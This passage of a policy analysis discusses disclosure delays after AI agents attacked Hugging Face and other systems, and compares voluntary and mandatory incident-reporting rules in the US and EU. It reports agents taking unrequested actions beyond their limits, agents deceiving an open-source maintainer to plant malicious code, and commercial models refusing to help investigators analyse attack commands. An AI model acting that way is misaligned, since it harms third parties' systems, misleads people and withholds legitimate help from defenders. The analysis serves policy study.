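The dates for Hugging Face come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and those for Anthropic from Anadolu Agency's report of July 2026. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) treats both companies' accounts as preliminary because the organisations involved wrote them and no independent party had confirmed every detail.

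Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. The delay mattered to the investigation because OpenAI held the record of what the agents did, while Hugging Face had to reconstruct events from its own side. According to Siddik, commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

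Anthropic's disclosure came at least 91 days after the first break-in, counting from April 30, the latest possible date. Most of that time passed before OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic published within days of starting that check, which suggests it was willing to report, but the earlier delay reflects less well on its monitoring. It might have taken longer to look if OpenAI had not disclosed first.

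AISI published a technical report on its agents' attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience*, a commentary by the consultancy Public Digital, praised the report's depth and clarity. The agents had tried to deceive the project's maintainer, so he had some idea that something was wrong before any official notice.

The Medicare portal is the clearest example of a late warning. In 84 days, an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion may delete the logs it would need to investigate it, because many companies keep detailed logs for only 30 or 90 days to save money.

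Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published embarrassing accounts. Advocates of a legal duty to report can answer that this record contains only the cases that somebody chose to disclose or a victim noticed, so it can't show how many other cases there were.

A reporting deadline alone would not have prevented the longest delay. If each of Anthropic's three incidents occurred in a separate one of its 141,006 test runs, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them (1,000 × 3 ÷ 141,006). A developer can miss such incidents for months without breaking a rule that requires it to report them within 72 hours of finding them. The rule would also have to require the developer to monitor every run, probably with automated tools.

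### The October 2026 practices

The US government has asked for much of this on a voluntary basis. On 16 October it published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which has ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three cover reporting, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes what they ask for:

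- Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding.
- Make any report that the law requires, then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about AI-specific incidents and near-misses.
- Publish the details where appropriate. The Vanguard USA reports that this should happen as early as feasible, which leaves the timing to the company.

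If OpenAI had discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack sooner and followed the first of these practices, Hugging Face could have used the agents' transcripts as well as its own logs.

The practices apply to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set by whoever runs it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, so it isn't a control incident when a hijacked agent forwards patient records. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in at Zero Energy wasn't one either, because AISI had told it to break in.

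However, a control incident doesn't have to affect an outside party, so the unrequested supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations would seem to qualify, although no real system was at risk. This makes the practices unusual, because they cover a kind of test result that the mandatory incident rules leave out. But the report would go to CAISI and the NSA, and a utility would see it only if the agent had affected the utility's systems or the tester published the details.

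Reporting to those two agencies may also carry some legal risk. A company that sends indicators to the government electronically generally has to use Homeland Security's system to get the 2015 law's protection from lawsuits. A report sent only to CAISI or the NSA may not qualify, and an account of an agent's strange behaviour may not contain an indicator. The agencies could remove some of this doubt by accepting reports through Homeland Security's system.

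The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for reasonable behaviour in contracts, insurance and litigation. A developer that ignores them might then struggle to defend itself in court. The lawyers also point out that the document doesn't discuss legal privilege, and suggest having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. Companies that do this may share less of what they find, or share it later.

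MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and examine what information organisations should share about AI incidents. NIST is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm.

### What the mandatory rules cover

The main US rule for operators isn't in force yet. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) ordered CISA to write a reporting rule by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline, and the rule has been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. Europe and some American states have rules of their own:

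| Rule | Who reports what, and to whom | Does a test result with no incident count? | Do operators see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, once the rule is final | Operators tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 | No | CISA passes on defensive measures and publishes anonymised findings |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay | Not as an incident, but developers that signed the EU's code of practice send the Office reports that include test results | Only what the developer or the Office publishes |
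| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators warn a national authority or response team of significant incidents within 24 hours, and send more detail within 72 | No, though they may report threats and near-misses voluntarily | Sometimes, as warnings from the national team |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days; if lives are in immediate danger, they alert an authority within 24 hours | Not as an incident, but the largest developers send the Office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally | Only an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
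| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers tell an office in the state's Department of Financial Services about safety incidents within 72 hours | Not as an incident | Only what the office publishes |

None of these rules would require AISI or OpenAI to send the Zero Energy results to an electricity company. The rules on incidents also have high thresholds. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met that definition. The EU AI Act's definition covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent that explored a utility's control network without changing anything might not qualify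 either.

A utility would want to hear about that agent. The rules on developers seem to be meant instead to tell governments when a model has done serious harm. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting to the public purposes it serves. If the purpose is to warn operators, a finding they can act on should trigger a report, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The deadline could run from the end of the test, and the law would have to name an agency to send operators a version of the report they can use.

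A legal duty to report every alarming result could lead developers to run fewer tests, or to stop a test before it produces such a result. The EU AI Act partly prevents this by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them. Without a duty to test, a duty to report would put the largest burden on the developers that test most thoroughly.

More rules would also add paperwork. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found in July that several sectors already faced potentially duplicative reporting requirements. At a small water company, the technician who fills in the forms may also have to get the pumps running again. A legal duty on developers and evaluators would fall on organisations that have more lawyers and deal with fewer emergencies.

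The two camps' proposals can be combined. CIRCIA makes reporting compulsory, but it also bars lawsuits based solely on a report and limits how regulators can use one. Congress could do the same for test results. It could also let the duty to share override confidentiality agreements, which the 2015 law leaves in place. Industry groups would probably still object to the extra cost and to giving the government sensitive details about unreleased models.

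Congress is considering narrower measures. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. The White House task force has also discussed national standards for how developers report incidents, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*.

#### The ROOT CAUSE Act

A House Republican bill, Representative Morgan Luttrell's ROOT CAUSE Act, would also create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent more. ExecutiveGov reports that the board couldn't make or enforce rules, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. The board would select incidents using published criteria, and a majority of its members would have to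 vote for each investigation.

The board could combine developers' run records with victims' logs, and the protection from liability might make companies more willing to cooperate. But ExecutiveGov's account mentions no power to demand records, and a company facing a lawsuit could withhold them.

The board would also study only major incidents, after they had happened, so it wouldn't investigate a finding that an agent can cross a utility's network in a simulation. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, somebody will have to introduce it again. The bill has a Democratic co-sponsor, Ritchie Torres, which may help it in the next Congress.
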